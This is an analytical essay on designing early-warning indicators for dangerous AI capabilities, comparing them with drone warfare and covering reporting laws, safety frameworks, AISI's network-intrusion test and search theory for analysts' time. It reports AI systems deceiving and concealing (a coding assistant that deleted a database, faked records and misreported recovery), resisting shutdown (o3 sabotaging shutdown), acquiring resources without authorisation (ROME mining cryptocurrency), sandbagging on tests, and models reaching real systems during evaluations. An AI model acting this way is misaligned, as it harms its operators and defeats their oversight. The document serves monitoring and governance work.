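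Most governments are not well prepared to hear about such incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a large group of mostly Chinese experts, used public information to compare the readiness of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

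### Players of a text game

Hobbyists sometimes discover capabilities that a model already had. In 2020, some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, reportedly found that the model did better at arithmetic if they had a character work through the problem step by step. Researchers at Google published the technique in January 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting, and it became central to how models solve hard problems. The evidence for the players' discovery is mainly informal posts, and some professional researchers may well have noticed the same thing, so this case deserves less weight than the ROME case.

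If the story is right, anyone who tested GPT-3's arithmetic in 2020 by asking only for the answer would have underestimated it, while people playing a game had better information. A developer's test shows what a model can do with that developer's prompts, and thousands of users will try things the testers didn't think of.

Hobbyists report a great deal, but little of it is usable. Axios' article on ROME mentions that an engineer, Dan Botero, had built an agent that decided, unprompted, to look for a job. That might be a sign of something important or the result of a loosely worded instruction, and nobody else can tell which without the instructions and logs.

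### AI in weapons

AI capabilities can also appear in small wars, since some weapons now use AI to recognise and follow targets. Among the wars described so far, the only case with a documentary record is the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and no outsider has established whether it chose its own targets.

Specialists in AI safety have little reason to pursue the question, because much of their work excludes weapons. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges that military uses are an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them because it focuses on civilian applications. Its definition of frontier AI includes leading models in specialised fields, along with robots and other physical systems built on them, and its definition of an AI incident includes events in which a system's use causes physical injury. If a drone used a leading vision model to find and kill someone, the drone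 would count as frontier AI and the killing as an AI incident, but both would fall outside the report. The European Union's AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

There is a reasonable case for dividing the work between AI safety researchers and arms control experts. The software that steers a small drone towards a vehicle has little in common with a general-purpose model that writes exploits, and a safety researcher who studied it would learn almost nothing about the next version of Claude. Arms control experts already work on autonomous weapons. But a war is one of the few places where an AI system acts against people who are trying hard to defeat it, so it can provide evidence about how such systems fail under pressure. A laboratory would struggle to produce the same evidence, yet safety researchers and arms control experts each have a good reason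 to leave it to the other group.

### What the leading laboratories keep private

The strongest AI capabilities usually appear first inside a few large companies, where staff can use a model before the public knows it exists. Raschka points out that figures for how far open models lag don't account for this, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had more access to the inside of an AI company than most outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and gave it data on training and computing, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible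 range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. If the estimate is right, other kinds of AI warning will have to come earlier to be useful.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential material could help rival developers move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The UN's passage on the Kargu-2 gave readers no such guide. Still, readers cannot weigh evidence they cannot see, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

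The published evidence had some value. Mowshowitz notes that a document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that adding unreleased models raised one estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small difference compared with METR's range. The private data mattered more for deciding whether the acceleration was real, because someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had not lastingly changed. The private data also mattered for judging how far the acceleration could go, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of what might slow it down. Skilled observers had misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team was surprised.

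The outside check also came late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

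In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the laboratories are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also explain that the laboratories may not volunteer the figures because a company that publishes them alone might help its competitors or invite regulation, so each would rather the others went first.

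Turkey and the Emirates were just as reluctant to describe how their weapons had performed in Libya. But a crashed drone leaves wreckage that outsiders can photograph and trace, as Conflict Armament Research did with the Qasef-1. A model that stays on its developer's computers produces no comparable evidence. The analogy with peripheral wars is weakest here, because more outside attention would not reveal a capability its owner has kept private.

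### Results that others can repeat

Unlike a war, an AI test can be repeated, which partly makes up for this. Analysts still argue about whether Azerbaijan's drones would have succeeded against working jammers, but anyone with enough computing power can rerun GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues attacked six versions of Firefox, so their result does not depend on a lucky match between the model and one version. Someone else could repeat the test with a different browser, a smaller budget or a newer defence, changing one condition at a time. These tests would provide evidence of whether the result holds under other conditions, which defence ministries lacked for Azerbaijan's drones in 2020.

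Results are easiest to repeat with open-weight models, since a developer can change or withdraw a closed one. Events that happened during training are much harder to repeat. ROME's behaviour arose while the agent was training on Alibaba's servers, and an outsider with only the finished model could not replay that process. Repeating the Medicare breach would require a copy of the portal as it stood in June. Even a test that others can rerun uses artificial conditions. For example, no security team is watching a browser on a test machine. If a second team fails to reproduce a result, the capability may be absent, or the team may have prompted the model badly, as early testers of GPT-3 may have done.

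### Who has to report

Legislators have begun to require AI developers, mainly the largest, to disclose some information they would otherwise keep private. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for incident reports. It also requires safety frameworks only from developers above $500 million in revenue, but its reporting requirement covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that only a well-funded developer can afford.

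The lag figures support this design. If open models reach a given level months after closed ones, a regulator who hears from the leading developers will usually learn of a danger before it spreads, and small companies are spared burdensome paperwork. But the regulator gets this early warning only if the reports describe capabilities. The reports these laws require within hours or days cover incidents, so a model that could cause great harm but has not yet done so does not trigger one.

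California's law also defines an incident narrowly. It covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach probably did not qualify because its direct effects were minor. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to tell Canberra.

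ROME would almost certainly have fallen outside these laws too. Alibaba earns far more than $500 million a year, but a reportable incident has to involve a model above the computing threshold, and ROME was much too small. Zhipu is in Beijing, where California and New York officials have little power to enforce a deadline. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and does harm with it is not a developer under these laws and has no duty to report, and neither does a hobbyist who discovers that a familiar model can do something new.

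Outsiders will see little of what the laws do collect. California keeps the individual reports confidential, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. Sarma and colleagues warn that if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. In 2026, an open model that could build exploits appeared about four months after a closed one.

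## Writing a warning indicator for an AI capability

The incident reports that California and New York require will arrive after something has gone wrong. To get earlier warning, analysts have to write down in advance what to look for, as British and American analysts did for Soviet attacks in 1948. Three organisations have published designs for AI warning indicators, which differ in what is observed, what triggers a warning and what happens next.

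### Three existing designs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took over the Cold War method in the framework they wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It concerns loss of control, a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The seven indicators are kinds of behaviour:

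- Scheming: pursuing a goal covertly while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators and other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, for example by hiding errors.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond the system's limits.
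- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that the system picked up in training and its developers did not intend.
- Drift: gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated updates and use.

An indication is a documented case of the behavior that a warning indicator describes. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database while under instructions not to make any changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and wrongly told the operator that the data could not be restored. In early trials by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

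The indications together determine a warning level.

| Level | What analysts have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, in tests or in use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
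| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Failed controls and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend their levels as thresholds for a stronger response, but they attach no response, responsible person or deadline to any of them. They left mitigation to later publications and took no position on which level applied in February 2026, when they published.

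Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, monitors abilities instead of behaviour. In the procedure introduced in Google DeepMind (2024), researchers identify the ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability it would need to do so. The company calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level, and it is a capability threshold in the sense used so far. Staff then test the leading models with *early-warning evaluations*, often enough to be warned before a model reaches that level. A result above the alert threshold triggers a mitigation plan. If a model crossed the alert threshold before the protections were ready, the first version of the framework provided for a halt to further deployment or development, or for extra measures such as more precise tests.

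Google DeepMind (2025) later revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and in April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. The framework now has such a level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to recognise its circumstances.

On 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, assessed the model against both kinds of level and considered whether it recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. A model that hid its abilities would defeat any alert threshold. Armenia was misled in a similar way in July 2020, when it judged Azerbaijan's drones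 by the few that Azerbaijan had chosen to use.

*Precursory Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) proposed a finer-grained alarm based on precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Apollo would arrange these skills in zones, from basic ones to those closest to unacceptable risk. Developers would report each skill to a government body, such as the British AI Security Institute (AISI) or the EU's AI Office, as soon as they found it and before they released the model. These bodies would alert one another, and would guard the information more closely the nearer the skill was to unacceptable risk. Companies could also use the skills to trigger commitments in their own safety policies.

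The idea resembles Patton's definition of an indicator as something the Soviets *must* do before a war, and it has the same weakness. A list of necessary steps covers only the routes its writers thought of. In 2018 an analyst could reasonably have assumed that nobody could hit Abqaiq with a drone until the Houthis had drones with enough range. But the weapons that struck in September 2019 came from the north, and if Iran launched them, the range of the Houthis' drones was irrelevant.

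| Design | What the watcher observes | What raises the alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST levels | Behaviour in tests and in use | The number, spread and overlap of indications | A higher level, with no set response |
| Early-warning evaluations | Scores on tests of particular abilities | A result above the alert threshold | A mitigation plan, and possibly a halt |
| Precursory capabilities | Skills on the way to a dangerous ability | The first sight of such a skill | A report to government institutes, and possibly company commitments |

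### How the levels would have ranked the wars

If a warning office in 2017 had applied the IST levels to weapons, counting use in war as deployment, it would have recorded the Houthis' explosive boat attack on the Saudi frigate Al-Madinah that January as one incident, which is Level 2. Further Houthi attacks might have raised the level, but a pattern across different users would not have appeared until October 2022, when Ukraine's boats were already hitting the Russian fleet. Vice Admiral Donegan recognized what the weapon could do to shipping within three weeks, from the Al-Madinah attack alone.

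The levels have no rule for when to lower them. Islamic State's quadcopters would have reached Level 3 or higher with the group's bombing in the spring of 2017. By that September they had almost vanished, and an office that counted current incidents would have lowered the level five years before small drones became a serious danger to the Russian army.

The method works well for the Houthis' one-way attack drones. The group launched so many at Saudi Arabia that the office would have set a high level well before the Abqaiq attack. Incident counts track a capability closely when it spreads through repeated use by the same people.

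The AI cases from 2025 and 2026 give results much like the explosive boat's. ROME, the agent that opened a connection to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's processors, matches the indicator for unauthorised resource acquisition almost exactly, and unexpected network connections are among the signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tell watchers to look for. But the incident happened during training, so a strict reader would put it at Level 1. The Medicare breach happened to a real government portal and would reach Level 2.

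The levels do not depend on numbers alone, since Level 3 allows for two indicators in one system and Level 4 for three in a single case. This helps less than it should, because the wording of Level 4 leaves it unclear whether an analyst needs all of the listed signs or only one. If one is enough, the deleted database alone put the world at Level 4 in 2025, because that incident involved both concealment and measurable harm. If all are needed, no single incident can reach Level 4, because the list begins with widespread incidents.

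There is still good reason to count incidents, because single reports are often wrong or vague. The Kargu-2 passage led to headlines about killer robots, although its two paragraphs did not establish that the drone had chosen a target. An office that kept it at Level 2 would have been right. In the earlier example of a hundred new weapons, waiting for one more sign also helped, provided it left enough time to act.

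Waiting is acceptable for weapons that take years to spread, but much less so for a capability like building exploits, which went from Anthropic's restricted model to a freely downloadable one in about four months.

The trouble comes from using one number to rate both how strong the evidence is and how serious the reported behaviour would be if the report were true. The Kargu-2 report was weak evidence of something serious. ROME's developers had complete logs, so they had strong evidence of behaviour that did little damage but could matter much more in a more capable agent. An office that recorded the two ratings separately could investigate the drone at once without alarming anybody, and could tell other laboratories about ROME without waiting for a second case.

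### Rules drawn from the failures

The wars also suggest how to word an indicator. The cases are few and hand-picked, like the ten weapons in the earlier table, so the rules below are sensible precautions that nobody has shown to improve warning.

The entry should describe a function rather than a product. An indicator based on TB2s destroying armoured vehicles would have stopped registering much in the summer of 2022, when Ukraine mostly stopped risking them over the front, even though smaller drones were about to destroy such vehicles in far greater numbers. In AI, the product is usually a particular model or test. For example, AISI's *The Last Ones* is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and an indicator defined as completing it would have been triggered once and provided no new information since.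 A function can also be too broad, as "can hack" would be, because models have been able to do some hacking for years. The wording has to specify the act, the kind of target and the amount of human help.

Before a result comes in, the indicator's entry should list the conditions that would stop it from transferring. In July 2020, Armenia's officers took credit for shooting down drones, but the useful question was what would happen if Azerbaijan sent many more, flying higher. Once a result is known, people can easily find a condition that suits their opinion. Drone enthusiasts left out the fact that Armenia's launchers were obsolete, while sceptics cited it without checking whether other armies had anything better. The entry should also note who could change each condition and how quickly. In 2023, Russian jamming seemed likely to obstruct small drones for a long time, but it did so for only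 about two years.

The indicator should also cover the skill and money the capability requires. Oryx's list of TB2 strikes in Libya leaves out the Turkish support that made the later strikes possible, so a ministry that relied on it would have underestimated what it had to buy. With AI, overestimating the requirements is the more likely mistake. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in.

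A warning indicator should give the price per success, not per attempt. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one AISI test of fixed length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a bargain only if it gets as far as the others.

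Success by a second, independent user is strong evidence. Saudi planners should have concluded from the May 2019 attack on Saudi oil pumping stations, launched from Iraq, that the method was no longer confined to Yemen. But Iran was probably involved in both places, so the two users may not have been independent. GLM-5.3 is a better example in AI, because its maker, Zhipu, is a different company in a different country from Anthropic. An indicator should never require this evidence, though, because for the explosive boats a second user would have come too late.

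Finally, the entry has to name who must act, and by when. In the case of Ukraine's interceptor drones, even an American official who had seen the offer did not name the person who turned it down. AI companies' safety policies have a similar problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and at least one company, Google, has since revised its policy. But outsiders checking whether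 a company kept a commitment have only its wording to go on.

Stelling and colleagues recommend an if-then form, in which a company sets a limit for the danger and a matching standard for its protections. If a model exceeds the limit, the company must meet the standard or pause. This form works well for the last field of an indicator, provided the field also includes a name and a date.

### A worked example: unaided intrusion into a hardened network

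In December 2026 AISI published a result that can fill in all the fields. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The test's designers followed standard defensive practice, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had left a weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI planted none this time, so a model had to find its own way through.

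AISI gave the network to three OpenAI models. The times and prices below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50, and the median run took almost three times as long. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months people spent building the Zero Energy network, but nobody has published how long human attackers would need to break into it.

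A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out rates much below 78 per cent with reasonable confidence, and the difference between 78 and 100 per cent hardly matters to an attacker who can try again.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI saw models do what it called "original and experimental security research" in its simulated networks for the first time. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

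An indicator built on this test could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Given only a general goal and no human help, an AI system takes over a company network that follows standard defensive practice and has no planted weakness |
| Latest indication | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs, 10–13 November 2026 |
| Strength of evidence | High for the simulation, much lower for a real company |
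| Conditions that could stop transfer | Active defenders, no starting access, working safeguards, a larger network |
| Skill and money | $168 in model use at the median, plus a version of the model without safeguards |
| Independent users | None yet, as both successful models come from OpenAI |
| Who acts, and by when | OpenAI, before release; AISI, with the follow-up tests, by the end of January 2027; network operators, by mid-March 2027 |

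The function is close to one that OpenAI already uses. One criterion for its "Critical" cyber rating, the highest in its safety policy, is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in mid-November. It also tightened the safeguards on cyber requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security specialists. OpenAI had therefore acted on its own threshold about two weeks before AISI's results became public.

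The independence field is the easiest to misread, because the table of results shows two successes. OpenAI made both models, and the second is an update of the first, so they are no more independent than Turkey's TB2s in Libya and in Karabakh. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, adds a second test of one of these models, using real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent of the easy, medium and hard challenges. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the older model did slightly better as the tasks got harder. But the jump between the models is large on both tests, and the unsolved Elite challenges leave room for an indicator to go off again.

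The dates in the table are suggestions, not deadlines that AISI or the network operators have set. The operators' date is based on the lag between closed and open models, which AISI estimated in July at four to seven months for cyber abilities. Counted from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, that lag would end between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautioned that the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability, but GLM-5.3 repeated one within about four months, so it is prudent to plan for the early date.

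Operators already have advice from NCSC, which responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day AISI published its results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advises IT teams to expose less of their networks to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. This specifies who should act and how quickly, which is more than most warnings in the wars did. But it is still only advice, and exposing less to the internet mostly guards against an attacker's first entry, the part of an attack that Zero Energy tested least.

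### Stating the discounts and removing them

An analyst who has low confidence that the AISI result applies to real networks can help the reader more by listing each reservation with the test that would settle it. The reader learns almost nothing from the words "low confidence" alone, because they don't show what would raise the confidence.

| Discount | Likely effect on the result | Test that would settle it |
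|---|---|---|
| No security team watched the network | Overstates success against a company that has one | The same network with defenders who can respond |
| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems | Overstates the ability to get in from outside | AISI's next version, with separate outside and inside starting points |
| AISI tested without safeguards | Overstates what the public could do with OpenAI's service | The released model, with testers who try to get round its safeguards |
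| The network was small, without cloud systems or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search | A larger network that has both |
| The models had no internet access | Probably understates, since they could not look anything up | The same test with closely supervised access |

Some of these are smaller than they look. The models started without passwords but with a foothold inside, as if somebody had already broken in. In practice, somebody often has broken in already, and the agents that RAND's researchers watched took advantage of earlier break-ins.

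The safeguards discount depends on who the attacker is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which measure whether tricks can get a model to help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. But an intruder needs many answers in a row and risks losing the account, so the safeguards probably stop most people. They would not stop someone who had downloaded an equally capable open model and removed its safeguards.

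Internet access is the hardest to test responsibly, and AISI had good reason to keep the connection off. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the discounts work together. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the model could also get in from outside at 70 per cent. If it could, the chance that it would get past a working security team is 40 per cent, and if it managed that too, the chance that a criminal could get round the safeguards is 50 per cent. The chance of all three is

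0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14

If the benefit of acting in time is ten times the harm of a false alarm, the alert threshold is about 9 per cent, and the estimate is already above it with every discount applied. If AISI's next version shows that the model gets in from outside every time, the first figure becomes 1 and the result rises to 20 per cent. If somebody then releases an equally capable open model, the safeguards stop mattering and the result doubles to 40 per cent. If instead the model fails badly against live defenders and the second figure drops to 10 per cent, the original estimate falls to 3.5 per cent and the watcher should stand down.

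AISI can use an entry written this way to choose its next test. A clear failure on either test would cancel the alarm. On these figures, the model has a 30 per cent chance of failing to get in from outside and a 60 per cent chance of failing against a security team, so a test with active defenders is more likely to change the decision than the planned one on starting points. RAND's researchers also recommended active defenders, which AISI's tests have so far lacked, because passive networks may soon become too easy for tests on them to distinguish between models.

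A test can also understate a model's capability, because it shows only what the model did with one team's prompts and budget. AISI describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. An analyst who lists only the reasons to doubt a result will tend to set the probability too low, much as people who asked GPT-3 only for an answer underestimated its arithmetic.

### Acting on what a developer expects

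Warning indicators are usually triggered by an observation, but Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress can also be met when the company expects such progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

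The argument for waiting until somebody has observed the danger is that others can check an observation. Any tester with access to GPT-6.2 Astra and a similar network can check AISI's claim about the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its expectation in the same way, especially since METR, which had seen internal data, had to publish its assessment with much of the best evidence redacted. Companies also have reasons to slant such statements. An announcement that research is accelerating warns the public but is also good news for investors, and a securities filing reaches both. A rival that found the threshold inconvenient could just as easily decline to state an expectation.

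The British warnings about AI and hacking in 2026 show the problem with waiting for evidence of attacks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". By September no matching rise in attacks had been seen. On 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it dated to September.

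So the attacks had probably begun to increase while officials were still reporting no increase. An organisation that acted on the June forecast had about three months to prepare, while one that waited for the NCSC to observe the change heard about it some two months after the attacks began to rise. The two November statements do not cover quite the same thing, since one concerned exploitation in general and the other attacks that used AI. The forecast is only partly confirmed, and the change fell well short of a transformation, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not have got before.

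Forecasts of AI progress in 2026 were mostly too low. AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer than one attempt, and repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. Outsiders also underestimated how much AI would speed up Anthropic's research. A developer that waited for proof would have been late each time. But a year of errors in one direction is weak evidence for trusting every forecast. Forecasts in other fields have been too optimistic, as the makers' promises for the Uran-9 were.

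Both kinds of trigger are useful if they lead to different actions. A forecast can justify measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as ordering tests, hiring security staff and drafting rules for restricted access. Withholding a finished model costs a company much more, so it is reasonable to expect an observation first, or at least a test that comes close. In May 2025 Anthropic acted on evidence between the two. It applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

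A forecast also needs a date and a result that would show it was wrong. The Five Eyes warning had a rough date, so we can now judge its accuracy. If Anthropic published how large a speed-up it expected and by which month, outsiders could later compare the forecast with what happened, even without seeing the evidence behind it. Without those figures, nobody can tell when the company should drop its precautions, or whether its next forecast deserves more trust than the last.

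The case for acting on a forecast alone is strongest for the release of an open-weight model. The developer cannot take the model back, so a warning issued only after the first observed attack comes too late.

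## Dividing analysts' time between the leading laboratories and everything else

An indicator works only if somebody is watching where the sign appears. An office that follows AI could spend all its time on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest models, and never hear of an agent mining cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers. Or it could follow dozens of smaller developers and understand none of them well. Mathematicians have studied this kind of choice since the Second World War, when the US Navy had to decide where to send a limited number of aircraft to search for submarines.

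### What the last hour is worth

The basic problem in the theory of search, according to *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961), is how to divide a fixed amount of searching to maximize the chance of finding an object somewhere in a given area. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on this problem for the navy. His *The Theory of Search* (1957) completed a three-part account of the subject, some of which had first appeared in a confidential report.

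An analyst's version starts by giving each place i an importance wᵢ, which covers both how likely something worth knowing is to happen there and how much it would help to find out. If the analyst spends hᵢ hours on the place, the chance of noticing an event there is

1 − exp(−a × hᵢ)

where a measures how quickly watching pays off. With a = 0.1, one hour gives a chance of about 10 per cent, ten hours 63 per cent and twenty hours 86 per cent. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, because the analyst may already have noticed the event. Iida (1984) uses the same formula for a target hidden in one of several boxes, with a reward for finding it that depends on the box.

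The value of the whole week is the sum, over all places, of importance multiplied by the chance of noticing. A little more time at place i raises that value at a rate of wᵢ × a × exp(−a × hᵢ). If the rate differs between two places, the analyst can gain by moving a few minutes to where it is higher. Doing so lowers the rate there and raises it where the minutes came from, so the gains run out when the last hour is worth the same everywhere. For two places, this means

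h₁ − h₂ = ln(w₁ / w₂) / a

Suppose an analyst divides a 40-hour week between the leading laboratories (the centre), with an importance of 8, and a single peripheral place, with an importance of 2. If t hours spent watching either place catch a share 1 − e^(−0.1t) of its events, the centre should get ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14, more hours than the periphery, so the best split is roughly 27 hours and 13. The analyst then notices 93 per cent of events at the centre and 73 per cent at the periphery, which gives a score, weighted by importance, of 8.9 out of 10. Watching only the centre scores 7.9. The fortieth hour there adds about 0.015, while a first hour at the periphery would have added 0.19, more than twelve times as much.

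### When neglect makes sense

The periphery actually consists of many places. If ten places share its importance of 2 equally, the centre should get almost 37 hours more than any of them, which leaves about 17 minutes for each. Dividing the week this way raises its value only negligibly, from 7.85 to 7.86. With fourteen small places instead of ten, the best amount of time for each is zero.

An institution can therefore have good reasons to ignore most small wars and most small AI developers. By the same formula, the US Army of 1913 had less reason to ignore the fighting in the Balkans, because Lieutenant Miles had already observed it and reading his reports would have taken an afternoon.

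The best way for an office to divide its time depends on the hours that all offices together spend on each place, and this matters a good deal for AI. Suppose one office already spends 40 hours a week on the centre and publishes everything it notices, and a new office has another 40 hours to spend. The best plan for the two together is about 41 hours on the centre and nearly four on each of the ten small places. The new office should then spend less than an hour on the centre and the other 39 elsewhere. If the first office keeps its findings secret, the new office has to repeat its work.

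The best division of time also changes when one method covers many places at once. Suppose an hour of reading reports from all ten small places reveals only a quarter as much about each place as an hour of watching it directly (a = 0.025). This reading is still worth almost ten hours a week.

| Plan for a 40-hour week | Hours at the centre | Hours elsewhere | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 40 | 0 | 7.85 |
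| Centre and one place of importance 2 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 8.92 |
| Centre and ten places of 0.2, watched one by one | 37.2 | 2.8 | 7.86 |
| Centre and the same ten places, screened together | 30.2 | 9.8 | 8.04 |

The screening plan raises the chance of noticing an event at a small place from 3 to 22 per cent, while lowering the chance at the centre only from 98 to 95 per cent.

All of these numbers are invented, and the formula has two weaknesses. De Guenin pointed out that the exponential curve suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks in others. Someone who needs two hours to understand a developer's work gets nothing from 17 minutes, even if the curve predicts a gain. The importance figures are also guesses, and an analyst who never looks at a place cannot find out that its figure is wrong.

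### Ways to cover many places

Epidemiologists face the same problem, since no health service can test everyone with a cough. One solution is *sentinel surveillance*, in which a few clinics agree in advance to count certain cases and send samples to a laboratory in a standard way. In the spring of 2009, one of the first two Americans known to have the new H1N1 flu was a nine-year-old girl in Imperial County, California, near the Mexican border. Her clinic took a swab because it was part of a flu surveillance project. The virus was already spreading in Mexico, but laboratories there had not yet identified it.

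A few cloud companies, universities and firms that host open models could do this job for AI. They could agree to report each week, on a shared form, any agent that opened a connection or used computing power without a reason in its task. Alibaba's firewall detected the agent ROME doing both, but outsiders learned of it only from a technical paper.

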